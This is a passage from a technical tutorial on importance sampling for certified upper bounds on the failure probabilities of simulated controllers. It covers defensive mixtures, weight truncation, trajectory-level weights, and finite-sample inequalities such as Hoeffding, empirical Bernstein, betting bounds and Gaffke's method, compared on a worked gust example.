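With α = 0.9, the variance is at most about ten times that of crude Monte Carlo. In the two-region gust example with 10,000 runs, the true standard error falls from about 25 under N(4,1) to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ under the mixture. The mixture's standard error is still 1.8 times μ, so the estimate remains poor, but the weights can no longer reach the billions.

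As in Helal and Elvira's method, the tester has to calculate every weight with the full mixture density. Owen points out that dividing by the density of the component used for each draw gives a higher variance. It would also remove the ceiling on the weights, because draws from s would again have the weight p/s. Hesterberg advises drawing exactly (1 − α)n inputs from p and αn from s, instead of choosing the component at random for each draw, since this reduces the variance further. The draws then no longer share one distribution, so the tester must check that the inequality used for the upper bound allows this.

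### Choosing the share

A larger α sends more runs towards the failures that the tester already knows about, leaving fewer to find any others. The table shows this trade-off for 10,000 runs in the gust example with s = N(4,1). The relative error is for the one-region problem, and the last column gives the chance that at least one draw reaches X ≤ −3.5.

| α | W_max | Largest weight on X ≥ 4 | Relative error | Chance of reaching X ≤ −3.5 |
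|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (crude) | 1 | 1 | 178% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 1.18 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 6.0% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 1 | infinite | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Drawing half the inputs from p raises the relative error only from 2.1% to 3.2%, because the variance from known failures grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. Hesterberg found a similarly small increase in error when he estimated a normal tail probability of 1% from 40 draws. The mean squared error was 0.068 with a shifted normal proposal alone, 0.075 with a tenth of the draws from p, and 0.13 with half from p, compared with 2.475 for crude sampling.

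Hesterberg generally draws between 10% and 50% from p. The best choice within that range depends on what the tester can prove. If the tester can't limit where failures occur, the upper bound must use W_max, and a failure region that none of the n runs hit could have a probability of up to about 3W_max/n. For 10,000 runs this is 6 × 10⁻⁴ with α = 0.5 and 3 × 10⁻³ with α = 0.9, so moving from 0.5 to 0.9 gains little precision and makes the allowance for unseen failures five times larger. If the tester has proved a small b, unseen failures also have small weights, and an α near 1 does little harm.

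Dietrich and colleagues gave p more weight for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They based s on a learned set of failing initial conditions, which didn't contain every failure. They chose α = 0.15, so 85% of the draws came from p and W_max was 1.18. In a simpler problem, in which a car brakes behind another, the choice of α hardly affected how quickly their bound approached the true failure probability. That probability was about 0.8%, so even the draws from p included many failures.

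Hesterberg also describes choosing the share from a trial sample, by estimating the variance for each possible share and taking the share with the lowest estimate. This can be dangerous when the aim is an upper bound. In the two-region gust example, a trial sample that misses the left region would make α = 1 look best, and that choice removes the protection.

### Several failure-seeking distributions

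A mixture can contain more than one failure-seeking distribution, which lowers b when the tester knows several ways the system can fail. Hesterberg's main application was the oil stock of a large electricity company. Extreme demand in December, January or February alone could cause a shortage, as could high demand across several months. The total probability of a shortage was about 0.003. A single proposal that shifts every month towards high demand rarely produces a winter with one extreme month and two mild ones. The weights of such winters have no upper limit, even though the tester already knows about this kind of failure.

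Hesterberg first mixed this single proposal equally with p, which reduced the variance of the estimated shortage probability by a factor of 12 compared with crude sampling. He then replaced the single proposal with seven distributions, one for each combination of the three months, and still took half the draws from p. This reduced the variance by a factor of 55. Both mixtures had W_max = 2, so the improvement came from smaller weights on the shortages.

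Adding components can also waste draws. If s were the zero-variance proposal, for example, the draws from p would only add noise. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, build on a remedy that Owen and Zhou published in 2000. The remedy uses the component densities as control variates, which are quantities with known averages that an estimator can subtract to cancel some of its noise. For a mixture of densities q₁, …, q_J with shares α₁, …, α_J, the best coefficients give a variance of at most

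min over j of σⱼ²/(nαⱼ),

where σⱼ² is the variance of one run drawn from qⱼ alone. The tester does about as well as if only the draws from the best component had been made, without having to know which component that is. Equal shares give the best worst-case guarantee, but He and Owen consider them too conservative when there are many components, and they optimize the shares instead.

This result is about variance and doesn't provide a certified upper bound. Also, if the coefficients are estimated from the same sample, the estimate is no longer a plain average of independent terms. If the tester fixes the coefficients in advance, the terms remain independent, and they remain bounded because qⱼ/q can't exceed 1/αⱼ. The coefficients usually help little when the failure probability is small. Hesterberg found that a closely related correction, which uses the known average weight of 1, made an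 insignificant difference in that case, and he recommends the ordinary estimator.

### A wider distribution in place of p

The protective component can be a distribution h other than p. If h has share λ, then w(x) ≤ p(x)/(λh(x)), so W_max is at most 1/λ times the largest value of p/h. A wide h produces more draws in the tails than p does. In the gust example, if half the draws come from N(4,1) and half from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the ratio p/h is at most 2, so W_max is below 4. In the left failure region the weights are at most 0.04, and about 200 of the 10,000 draws land there, compared with one or two if the second half came from p.

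In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) add a heavy-tailed component to an improved version of the cross-entropy method. They argue that the commonly used light-tailed mixtures converge slowly and become unstable when failures are extremely rare. Their method starts with a large heavy-tailed share and reduces it as the proposal adapts. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio grows like 1/λ as the heavy-tailed share λ shrinks, so a tester who wants an upper bound has to calculate the ceiling for the final share and keep that share above zero.

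A wide component works much less well with many inputs. The lecture slides *Monte Carlo methods* consider d independent standard normal inputs and a proposal whose standard deviation in each of them is σ > 1. The weight is

w(x) = σ^d exp( −(1 − 1/σ²) Σ xᵢ²/2 ),

which is largest at the origin, so W_max = σ^d. For d = 100 and σ = 1.2 this is 8.3 × 10⁷. The variance of the weights is only about 133 by the formula in the slides (their printed value of 1.8 × 10⁴ is correct for 200 inputs, not 100). An upper bound based on W_max therefore suffers far more from the dimension than the estimate does.

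Inputs near the origin, where every disturbance is small, have the largest weights in this problem. If the tester could prove that all failures lie at least 12 units from the origin, b would be about 0.023, more than nine orders of magnitude below W_max. Without such a proof, p is the better protective component in high dimensions, because p/p equals 1 in any number of dimensions.

### Truncating the weights

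Sometimes the runs already exist, and the tester can't change the proposal. It is still possible to impose a ceiling t by ignoring failures with larger weights, provided that the bound then allows for everything that was ignored. The failure probability splits into two parts:

μ = P_p(X ∈ F and w(X) ≤ t) + P_p(X ∈ F and w(X) > t).

Importance sampling can estimate the first part, which equals E_q[w(X) 1{w(X) ≤ t} 1{X ∈ F}] and whose terms never exceed t. The sample can't say much about the second part, so the tester assumes the worst, that every input with a weight above t fails. This gives

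μ ≤ E_q[w(X) 1{w(X) ≤ t} 1{X ∈ F}] + u(t), with u(t) = P_p(w(X) > t).

Here u(t) is the uncovered mass at level t. Adding u(t) to a certified upper bound on the first part gives a certified upper bound on μ. If p and q are simple distributions, the tester can calculate u(t) exactly. Otherwise the tester can draw millions of inputs from p, calculate their weights without simulating the controller, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the number of weights above t.

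Raising t leaves less mass uncovered but increases the range of the terms in the first part. An inequality that uses only the ceiling t has to leave room for about 3t/n at 95% confidence, as in the zero-failure calculation above. For N(4,1), the weight is at most t when x ≥ 2 − ln(t)/4, so u(t) = Φ(2 − ln(t)/4), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 10,000 runs:

| t | Inputs covered | u(t) | 3t/n | Sum |
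|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ≥ 2 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |
| 250 | x ≥ 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.075 | 0.81 |
| 3,000 | x ≥ 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | above 1 |
| 3.6 × 10⁹ | x ≥ −3.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁶ | above 1 |

The best choice of t is near 250 and gives an upper bound of about 0.81 on a failure probability of 2.64 × 10⁻⁴. A million runs would reduce the bound only to about 0.37. Ten thousand crude Monte Carlo runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The truncated bound is nearly vacuous because N(4,1) rarely produces samples below zero, where half of the nominal distribution lies, and the calculation has to treat nearly all of that half as failing. If the tester could prove that most of those inputs were safe, the proven inputs would no longer count towards the uncovered mass.

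Léon Bottou and colleagues developed the same idea for online advertising in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012). They wanted to predict from existing records how an advertising system would have performed with different settings. They clipped the weights by setting every weight above a limit to zero, then reported two intervals. The outer interval covers the sampling error in the part they kept, and the inner interval covers the largest possible contribution of the part they discarded. Since the average of all weights is 1, they estimated the discarded mass as 1 minus the average of the clipped weights. Collecting more data can narrow a wide outer interval, but a wide inner interval requires a different sampling distribution.

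In the gust example, this division would show the tester that more draws from N(4,1) can't help. Bottou and colleagues found that the fifth-largest observed weight worked well as the limit. For 10,000 draws from N(4,1), that weight is about 170. The inner interval would then be about 0.76 wide, while the outer interval, by the central limit theorem, would extend only about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ on either side of the estimate. Bottou and colleagues admit in a footnote that the theory requires choosing the limit before seeing the data, so for a certified upper bound the tester should fix t from p and q beforehand.

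They also describe a tighter version, which caps large weights at t instead of setting them to zero. In the notation used here,

μ ≤ E_q[min(w(X), t) 1{X ∈ F}] + 1 − E_q[min(w(X), t)].

This is because capping removes w − t from each failure whose weight exceeds t. The total removed is at most the same excess summed over all inputs, safe or not, which is 1 − E_q[min(w(X), t)]. In the gust example, this lowers the best bound from about 0.81 to about 0.72, which is still useless.

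Both versions remain valid when q is zero on some inputs that p can produce, because those inputs count as uncovered. In the earlier example, the simulator's gust model cut off both distributions at −3.5, yet the average weight looked normal. Here the missing tail would add its probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ to u(t), and the bound would stay above μ, provided the tester calculates u(t) from the intended p rather than the faulty gust model.

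### Trajectories and the horizon

Most controllers run for many steps, and the weight of a run is then a product of one ratio per step, as in the random-walk example. Corso and colleagues allow the distribution of each disturbance to depend on the current state of the simulation. Write d(xₜ | sₜ) for this nominal distribution in state sₜ and g(xₜ | sₜ) for a failure-seeking one. If a proposal uses g throughout and starts from the same initial distribution, the weight over T steps is

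w = Π (t = 1 to T) d(xₜ | sₜ)/g(xₜ | sₜ).

If the likelihood ratio at each step is at most c, the ratio for a run of T steps is at most cᵀ. With a limit of 1.1 per step, the limit over 200 steps is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁸. With 10,000 runs and no failures, the resulting upper bound on the failure probability would be far above 1.

The defensive mixture avoids this growth if the tester applies it to whole runs. Before each run, the tester chooses once between the two distributions. With probability α every disturbance in the run comes from g, and otherwise every disturbance comes from d. The density of the whole sequence is then a mixture of two products, and the weight is

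w = 1 / (α e^L + 1 − α), with L = Σ ln[ g(xₜ | sₜ)/d(xₜ | sₜ) ].

Since e^L is positive, w is at most 1/(1 − α) for a run of any length. The simulator only has to keep a running total of L, whichever distribution generated the run.

Choosing afresh at every step, rather than once per run, produces a different proposal. The likelihood ratio for each step has a ceiling of 1/(1 − α), so the ceiling for a run of T steps is 1/(1 − α)^T. With α = 0.9 and 200 steps, this is 10²⁰⁰, compared with 10 for a single choice per run. To keep the ceiling at 10 while choosing at every step, the tester would have to lower α to about 0.011, and only two or three of the 200 disturbances in a typical run would come from g. Few runs have a ratio anywhere near 10²⁰⁰, but a bound that relies on the ceiling has to allow for ratios that large.

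Long horizons also make ordinary estimates harder. Owen reports a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) that importance sampling for a general integrand needs roughly e^D draws, where D is the average of ln w over inputs drawn from p (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the nominal disturbances are standard normal and g shifts their mean by 0.3 at each step, D is 0.045 per step, so e^D is about 8,100 for 200 steps and 66 million for 400. With one choice per run, D can't exceed ln W_max, so e^D stays below 1/(1 − α). For a failure indicator, a proposal that suits the failures can need far fewer draws, but the tester would need to know the failures to rely on this.

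### Proposals that react to the state

A failure-seeking distribution can be much more effective if it depends on the current state of the simulation. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network that takes the current state and returns the mean and covariance of a normal distribution for the next disturbance. In one of the paper's problems, a controller tries to keep a pendulum upright, and the pendulum can fall in either direction. The trained proposal pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans, so it produces falls in both directions. A cross-entropy method that used the same distribution in every state produced falls in only one direction.

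The simulator may also contain randomness that the proposal does not change, such as noise in the controller's decisions. Such random events have the same probabilities under p and q, so these cancel from the weight, which is still the product of the disturbance ratios.

Delecki and colleagues tested the method on four problems with failure probabilities between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵. The longest was a ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter aircraft, with six disturbances at each of 200 steps. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, the method's average error was at most 6% on every problem. On the pendulum, the cross-entropy estimates were on average 54% too low and varied little between trials, as happens when the sampling misses a failure region. The reference values came from ten million crude runs. On the pendulum, those runs would contain only about 200 failures, so the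 reference has a relative error of about 7%, and the experiment can't detect errors much smaller than that.

These estimates are good, but the proposal does not bound the weights. If the nominal disturbance is normal and the network returns a slightly smaller variance in some state, the ratio d/g is unbounded there. Delecki and colleagues fit the proposal with an objective that favours covering all failures, and they start training from the nominal distribution, but neither choice prevents the variance from falling below the nominal one. Analysing the network to rule this out in every state would be difficult, and even a proven bound for one step would have to be raised to the 200th power.

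A tester could instead freeze the trained network and use it as g in a mixture with one choice per run. The tester would then know before the first run that W_max is 1/(1 − α), whatever the network does. With α = 0.5, half of the new runs would be ordinary crude runs, and W_max would be 2 for both the pendulum's 20 steps and the F-16's 200. Calculating individual weights would still require running the simulation, because the network takes the state at each step as input. Calculating the uncovered mass u(t) also requires simulation, so truncation needs much more computation for state-dependent proposals.

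## Turning weighted samples into a finite-sample upper bound

Once the weights have a ceiling, the problem is the standard statistical one of finding an upper bound on the mean of independent variables that lie between 0 and a known limit. The variables are the weighted failures Zᵢ = w(xᵢ) 1{xᵢ ∈ F}. Each has mean μ, and their average is the estimate μ̂. Let W be the ceiling the tester has established, either W_max or the failure-set ceiling b. The tester fixes the proposal, W and n before the first run and draws the inputs independently.

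Statisticians usually state the relevant inequalities for variables between 0 and 1. Dividing each Z by W gives such variables, and multiplying the resulting bound by W gives a bound on μ. The bounds below are all in this rescaled form, and each holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Hoeffding and Bernstein

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives

μ ≤ μ̂ + W √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

It needs only independence and the ceiling. The margin shrinks as W/√n and takes no account of the variance, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 it is 0.0122 W. (The 1.4 × 10⁻² quoted earlier for clean crude runs came from the two-sided version.)

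Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ² of a single Z. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give it in a form derived from a closely related inequality of Bennett:

μ ≤ μ̂ + √( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) + W ln(1/δ) / (3n).

The ceiling now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n. The 1/√n term depends on σ, which a good proposal makes very small.

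The tester may not know σ², because it depends on where the failures are. Under the half-and-half defensive mixture, σ² in the one-region gust example is 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, and Bernstein's inequality gives a bound of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ with 10,000 runs. That is lower than 3W/n, or 6 × 10⁻⁴, which is roughly the lowest possible bound when the tester knows only the ceiling. The bound can be lower here because knowing that σ² is this small rules out a large undiscovered failure region. A tester who does not know σ² can replace it with Wμ, which is at least as large, and solve for μ, but the resulting bound is much looser.

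Hoeffding's paper also contains a sharper inequality, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, point out is less well known than the one that carries his name. Write a = μ̂/W. The upper bound is uW, where u is the solution above a of

a ln(a/u) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − u) ) = ln(1/δ)/n.

This bound treats every Z as if it were either 0 or W, the most variable data possible for a given mean. It is therefore looser than necessary when the observed weights are far below W, but much better than the usual formula when failures are rare.

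### The empirical Bernstein bound

Maurer and Pontil replaced the unknown σ² with the sample variance V. Rescaled to weighted failures, their bound is

μ ≤ μ̂ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Dietrich and colleagues apply this to controllers. Their theorem as printed mistakenly puts the last term under the square root, but the formula in their proof is correct.

The first term is the estimate. The second is the sampling error, a multiple of the standard error √(V/n). For δ = 0.05 the multiple is 2.72, compared with 1.645 for a one-sided normal bound. The third is the range term, which depends on the data only through n.

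The 7/3 in Maurer and Pontil's bound is the sum of 1/3 from Bernstein's inequality and 2 from a correction for the possibility that the sample variance is too small. For variables between 0 and 1, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by more than √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ/2. Multiplying this margin by the factor √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) from the second term gives about 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). Bernstein's inequality and the standard deviation bound may each fail with probability δ/2, so the formula has ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ).

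So six-sevenths of the range term is needed because the variance is unknown. Suppose that, on average, one of the n draws is a failure with weight W. Such failures add W/n to μ, but 37% of samples contain none of them, and in those samples neither μ̂ nor V reflects them. Only the range term, which is about 8.6W/n at 95% confidence, accounts for their possible contribution.

### The gust example with 10,000 runs

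In the one-region gust example with the proposal N(4,1) and δ = 0.05, a typical sample whose mean and variance match the true values gives an estimate of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and a sampling term of 0.18 × 10⁻⁵. The rest of the upper bound depends on what the tester has proved about the controller.

If the tester has proved that every failure lies at X ≥ 4, then W = e⁻⁸ = 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The range term is 0.03 × 10⁻⁵ and the upper bound is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, only 7% above μ.

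If we can prove only that every failure has X ≥ 3, the ceiling W is the weight at x = 3, which is e⁻⁴, or 0.018. With the same sample, the range term is 55 times larger, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the upper bound rises to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. The range term exceeds the sampling term once W is above about 2.1 × 10⁻³, which happens when the proven threshold for X is below 3.54.

If the tester has proved nothing about where failures can occur, the weights under N(4,1) have no finite upper bound. A defensive mixture with equal parts N(4,1) and the nominal distribution limits the weights to W = 2, but the range term alone is still 1.7 × 10⁻³. This is more than fifty times μ and almost six times the upper bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ from 10,000 crude Monte Carlo runs with no failures.

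An error in the proof invalidates the bound. In the two-region example, a tester who mistakenly assumes that all failures lie at X ≥ 4 would report a bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ when μ is 2.64 × 10⁻⁴.

### Betting against a candidate value

Part of the 1.7 × 10⁻³ comes from the looseness of the inequality. Bounds based on betting, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed for bounded variables, remove much of this looseness.

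Write Xᵢ = Zᵢ/W, which lies between 0 and 1, and let m be a candidate for its mean μ/W. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true mean is below m. Run i multiplies the capital by

1 + λᵢ(m − Xᵢ),

where the gambler chooses λᵢ between 0 and 1/(1 − m) before seeing run i. The upper limit on λᵢ keeps the capital from going negative. A safe run has Xᵢ = 0 and increases the capital, and a failure with a large weight reduces it. If the true mean is m or more, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the expected capital after n runs is at most 1. By Markov's inequality the capital then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The tester therefore rules out every m for which the gambler reaches 1/δ, and the upper bound is W times the point above which every m is ruled out.

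Any rule for choosing the bets gives a valid bound, provided that it uses only earlier runs. (The argument also allows a tester to stop early, which matters when the proposal changes during the experiment.) The rule decides how tight the bound is. Let v be an estimate of the variance of X from the earlier runs, K the current capital, and p = δK the fraction of the target reached so far. For a one-sided bound, three published rules are:

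- Waudby-Smith and Ramdas: λᵢ = √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (nv) ).
- Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*: λᵢ = √( 2 ln(1/p) / ((n − i + 1)v) ).
- Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*: λᵢ = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / ( p √((n − i + 1)v) ), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function.

The first rule is designed for the whole experiment and adjusts only to the variance. Voráček and Orabona recalculate each bet from the capital still needed and the runs left. A gambler who has reached the target should stop, and one who is far behind near the end should bet aggressively, since finishing just short of the target is no better than losing everything. They show that applying the same recalculation to Hoeffding's inequality never widens the interval and sometimes narrows it.

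Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas found that the recalculated bets still favour the wrong outcome, because they reward samples that cross the rejection line at any time, including ones that would have fallen back by the end. Their own rule follows the probability that the best test at the fixed sample size n will reject. In large samples, its interval is as narrow as the normal one. For a one-sided 95% bound, that means a margin of 1.645 standard errors, compared with 2.45 for Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's rule.

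These differences matter less when W is large. With the half-and-half mixture, v is so small that all three formulas give bets above 1/(1 − m) for most of the experiment, and the cap on the bet determines the result. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest limiting bets to a half or three-quarters of the maximum. When no run fails, a limit of one half gives a bound of about 6W/n and three-quarters gives about 4W/n, so for rare failures the tester should allow the full bet.

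Betting the maximum on every run even leads to a closed formula, because the capital becomes the product of (1 − Xᵢ)/(1 − m) over all runs. Setting it equal to 1/δ and solving for m gives

μ ≤ W [ 1 − ( δ Π (1 − Zᵢ/W) )^(1/n) ] ≈ μ̂ + W ln(1/δ)/n.

The approximation holds when every observed weight is far below W. In the half-and-half mixture, this all-in bound is 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, while the empirical Bernstein bound is 1.8 × 10⁻³.

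The all-in gambler loses all its capital if a failure has weight W, and the bound becomes W. A weight just below W takes away almost all the capital. In the two-region example, a single failure on the left has a weight extremely close to 2 and raises the all-in bound to about 5 × 10⁻³. A tester can guard against this by giving half of the initial capital to the all-in rule and half to one of the three rules above, and using the total. The total is always at least half of what the all-in rule would have alone, so when no run fails, the bound rises from 3.0W/n to at most 3.7W/n.

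### Gaffke's bound

A method that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 avoids choosing any bets. To get an upper bound on μ:

1. Add one imaginary run with Z = W to the n real ones.
2. Draw n + 1 independent exponential random numbers and divide each by their sum, so that they become random shares adding up to 1.
3. Average the n + 1 values of Z using these shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The bound is the value that a fraction 1 − δ of the averages fall below.

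The imaginary run serves the same purpose as the range term. Its share is about 1/n on average and about 3/n at the 95th percentile, so it raises the bound by up to about 3W/n. When every Z is 0 or W, the method gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. Gaffke conjectured that the method was also valid for other data. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data* that Vlassis and Thomas have proved the conjecture.

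Ming and colleagues also relate Gaffke's test to betting. The test rules out every m that a constant bet would rule out, even if the gambler picks the best constant bet after seeing the data. Gaffke's upper bound is therefore never above the all-in bound, and the two are equal when every observed Z is below the bound. In large samples, Gaffke's interval is as narrow as the normal one. Ming and colleagues construct tests that are sometimes stronger than Gaffke's, but they have not turned them into a generally tighter interval.

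Simulating the shares is easy but adds random error. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) computes the endpoints numerically in under a millisecond when the data take a few known values. Importance weights take many different values, but the tester can choose a grid in advance and round each Z up to the next grid value. Rounding up can only increase the mean, so the bound remains valid. Abraham has no proof that the program is numerically accurate, but its results agreed with exact reference values to 10⁻¹² of the range.

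The table compares the methods in the one-region gust example, again for a typical sample of 10,000 runs and 95% confidence. The true μ is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

| Method | N(4,1), failures proved to lie at X ≥ 4 | N(4,1), failures proved to lie at X ≥ 3 | Half-and-half mixture, nothing proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling W | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.018 | 2 |
| Hoeffding | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Hoeffding, sharper form | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
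| Bernstein, if σ² were known | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Empirical Bernstein | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| All-in betting | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gaffke | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Excluding the Bernstein row, which uses knowledge the tester doesn't have, Gaffke's bound is the lowest or tied for the lowest in every column. It also stays fairly low after a failure near the ceiling, as one left-hand failure in the two-region example raises it only to about 9.8 × 10⁻⁴. Still, every bound in the last column that a tester could obtain is higher than the 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ from clean crude runs. Using a better inequality lowers the bound by a factor of about three, whereas proving that failures lie at X ≥ 3 lowers Gaffke's bound by a factor of 17.

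Abraham compares intervals computed from very few runs, as when each simulation takes hours. The comparison used data with values 0, ½ and 1 and averaged the widths of two-sided 95% intervals over a grid of distributions. With 30 observations, the average width was 0.27 for Gaffke, 0.32 for Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method, 0.47 for Hoeffding and 0.85 for empirical Bernstein. With 10 observations, the empirical Bernstein interval covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Student's t interval, which many people would use by default, was slightly narrower than Gaffke's, but with 30 observations it contained the true mean as little as 31% of the time for some distributions.

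Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas compared bounds on much larger samples, up to a million. The ordinary version of their bound was often wider than Gaffke's in shorter experiments and generally narrower for low-variance data. A randomized version, which multiplies the target 1/δ by a random number between 0 and 1, was usually narrower than both. It is valid but awkward for certification, because two testers with identical data can report different bounds. At 95% confidence, the random number falls below δ in 5% of experiments, and a sample without failures then gets an upper bound of zero.

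### When no run fails

If none of the n runs fails, μ̂ and V are both zero, and empirical Bernstein reduces to its range term. The other bounds simplify too. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 they are the following multiples of W/n:

| Method | Bound with no failures |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 122 W/n |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.6 W/n |
| Bernstein with σ² replaced by Wμ | 7.9 W/n |
| Betting at half the maximum | 6.0 W/n |
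| Hoeffding (sharper form), all-in betting, Gaffke | 3.0 W/n |

The last row is W(1 − δ^(1/n)), which equals the binomial bound when W = 1. The previous section showed that the last row's value is the smallest possible for a tester who knows only the ceiling, so empirical Bernstein is 2.9 times looser than necessary on clean data. Collecting more runs doesn't remove this gap, because the ratio tends to 7 ln(2/δ)/(3 ln(1/δ)) as n grows.

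The methods that tie in the last row give different results when a crude Monte Carlo sample contains a single failure. With 10,000 runs, Gaffke's bound equals the Clopper–Pearson value of 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, the sharper Hoeffding form gives 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, and empirical Bernstein gives 1.2 × 10⁻³. The all-in betting strategy loses all its wealth at the failure.

### Equal weights

If all failures have the same weight, the tester can go back to counting. Suppose the proposal is p restricted to a set R, so that the tester draws from p and discards every input outside R before simulating it. The density of the proposal is p(x)/P_p(R) on R, and every draw has the weight P_p(R). The number of failures K is binomial, so the exact bound is

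μ ≤ P_p(R) · CP(K, n, δ),

where CP is the Clopper–Pearson bound for K failures in n runs.

Auffray and colleagues use this construction and stress that R must contain every failure. Otherwise the formula bounds only the probability of failures inside R. Calculating P_p(R) doesn't require running the system. If the tester estimates P_p(R) from random draws, they can replace it in the formula with a second Clopper–Pearson bound and divide δ between the two bounds.

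In the gust example, let R be the inputs with X ≥ 3, so that P_p(R) = 1.35 × 10⁻³. About 2.3% of draws from R fail, or 235 out of 10,000. The exact upper bound on that fraction is about 2.6%, which gives μ ≤ 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, lower than the 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ that Gaffke's method gave for N(4,1) with the same knowledge. N(4,1) gives a more precise estimate, but its weight ceiling is 0.018, almost 14 times the constant weight on R. If none of the 10,000 draws from R had failed, the bound would have been 4.0 × 10⁻⁷.

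### Bounding the probability of safe operation

There is another route that seems to avoid the ceiling altogether. The probability of safe operation is 1 − μ, so a lower bound on it gives an upper bound on μ, and lower bounds on non-negative variables don't need a ceiling. Choose a truncation level t in advance and let

Yᵢ = min(w(xᵢ), t) 1{xᵢ ∉ F}.

Truncation can only reduce the mean, so the mean of Y is at most 1 − μ for any weights. Each Y lies between 0 and t, so applying any of the inequalities above to t − Y gives a lower bound ℓ on the mean of Y, and therefore μ ≤ 1 − ℓ. Gaffke's test doesn't need the truncation, because the theorem that Ming and colleagues quote requires only independent, non-negative variables. For a lower bound, the imaginary run has the value 0, and the tester takes the δ quantile instead of the 1 − δ quantile.

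The upper bound on μ is valid but can't be small. In the best case, the proposal is p restricted to the safe inputs, and every Y equals 1 − μ. Gaffke's lower bound is then (1 − μ) δ^(1/n), which makes the upper bound on μ roughly μ + 3/n at 95% confidence. This is because n safe runs cannot rule out a failure set that the proposal samples with probability 3/n, and if the weights there are about 1, those failures also have probability about 3/n under p. Crude Monte Carlo gives the same 3/n without any weights.

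Most proposals do much worse. Safe operation is common under p, so p is close to the best proposal for estimating its probability, while a failure-seeking proposal draws too many runs from conditions that are rare under p. Under the half-and-half mixture, about half the draws have weights near 2 and most of the rest have weights near 0. The average of Y then has a standard error of about 0.01, and the upper bound on μ is near 0.016 even when the controller never fails. Under N(4,1) alone, the average weight is typically about 0.5, so the upper bound is at least about 0.5.

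Nearly all of this error comes from the average of the weights, whose true value is 1. Subtracting the safe part from the observed average instead of from 1 cancels the error, but it leaves the weighted sum of the failures, μ̂, and deriving an upper bound on μ from μ̂ again requires a ceiling.

### Choosing an inequality

The tester should choose the inequality before looking at the results. Computing three different 95% bounds and reporting the lowest can produce a wrong bound in up to 15% of experiments. Dividing δ among the three avoids this and loosens each bound only slightly, since δ enters only through a logarithm.

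The choice of bound also depends on how the tester draws from a mixture. If the tester follows Hesterberg's advice and fixes the number of draws from each component, draws from different components have different means. Maurer and Pontil's bound and both forms of Hoeffding's inequality still hold, because they allow independent variables with different distributions. The all-in bound also holds, because the product of the terms 1 − E[Xᵢ] is never larger than the nth power of their average. Gaffke's theorem and the variance-adapting bets require every draw to have the same mean, so a tester who wants to use them should choose the component at random for each run.

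| Situation | Suitable bound |
|---|---|
| Crude runs, or p restricted to a set that contains every failure | Clopper–Pearson, multiplied by the constant weight |
| Independent draws from one fixed proposal, with a known ceiling | Gaffke |
| As above, but the tester wants a bound with a short, self-contained proof | Betting, with half the capital on the all-in rule |
| Fixed numbers of draws from each part of a mixture, small ceiling and many failures | Empirical Bernstein |
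| Fixed numbers of draws from each part of a mixture, large ceiling | Hoeffding, sharper form |
| Later draws depend on earlier ones, but each Z keeps the mean μ given the past | Betting with one of the three adaptive rules |
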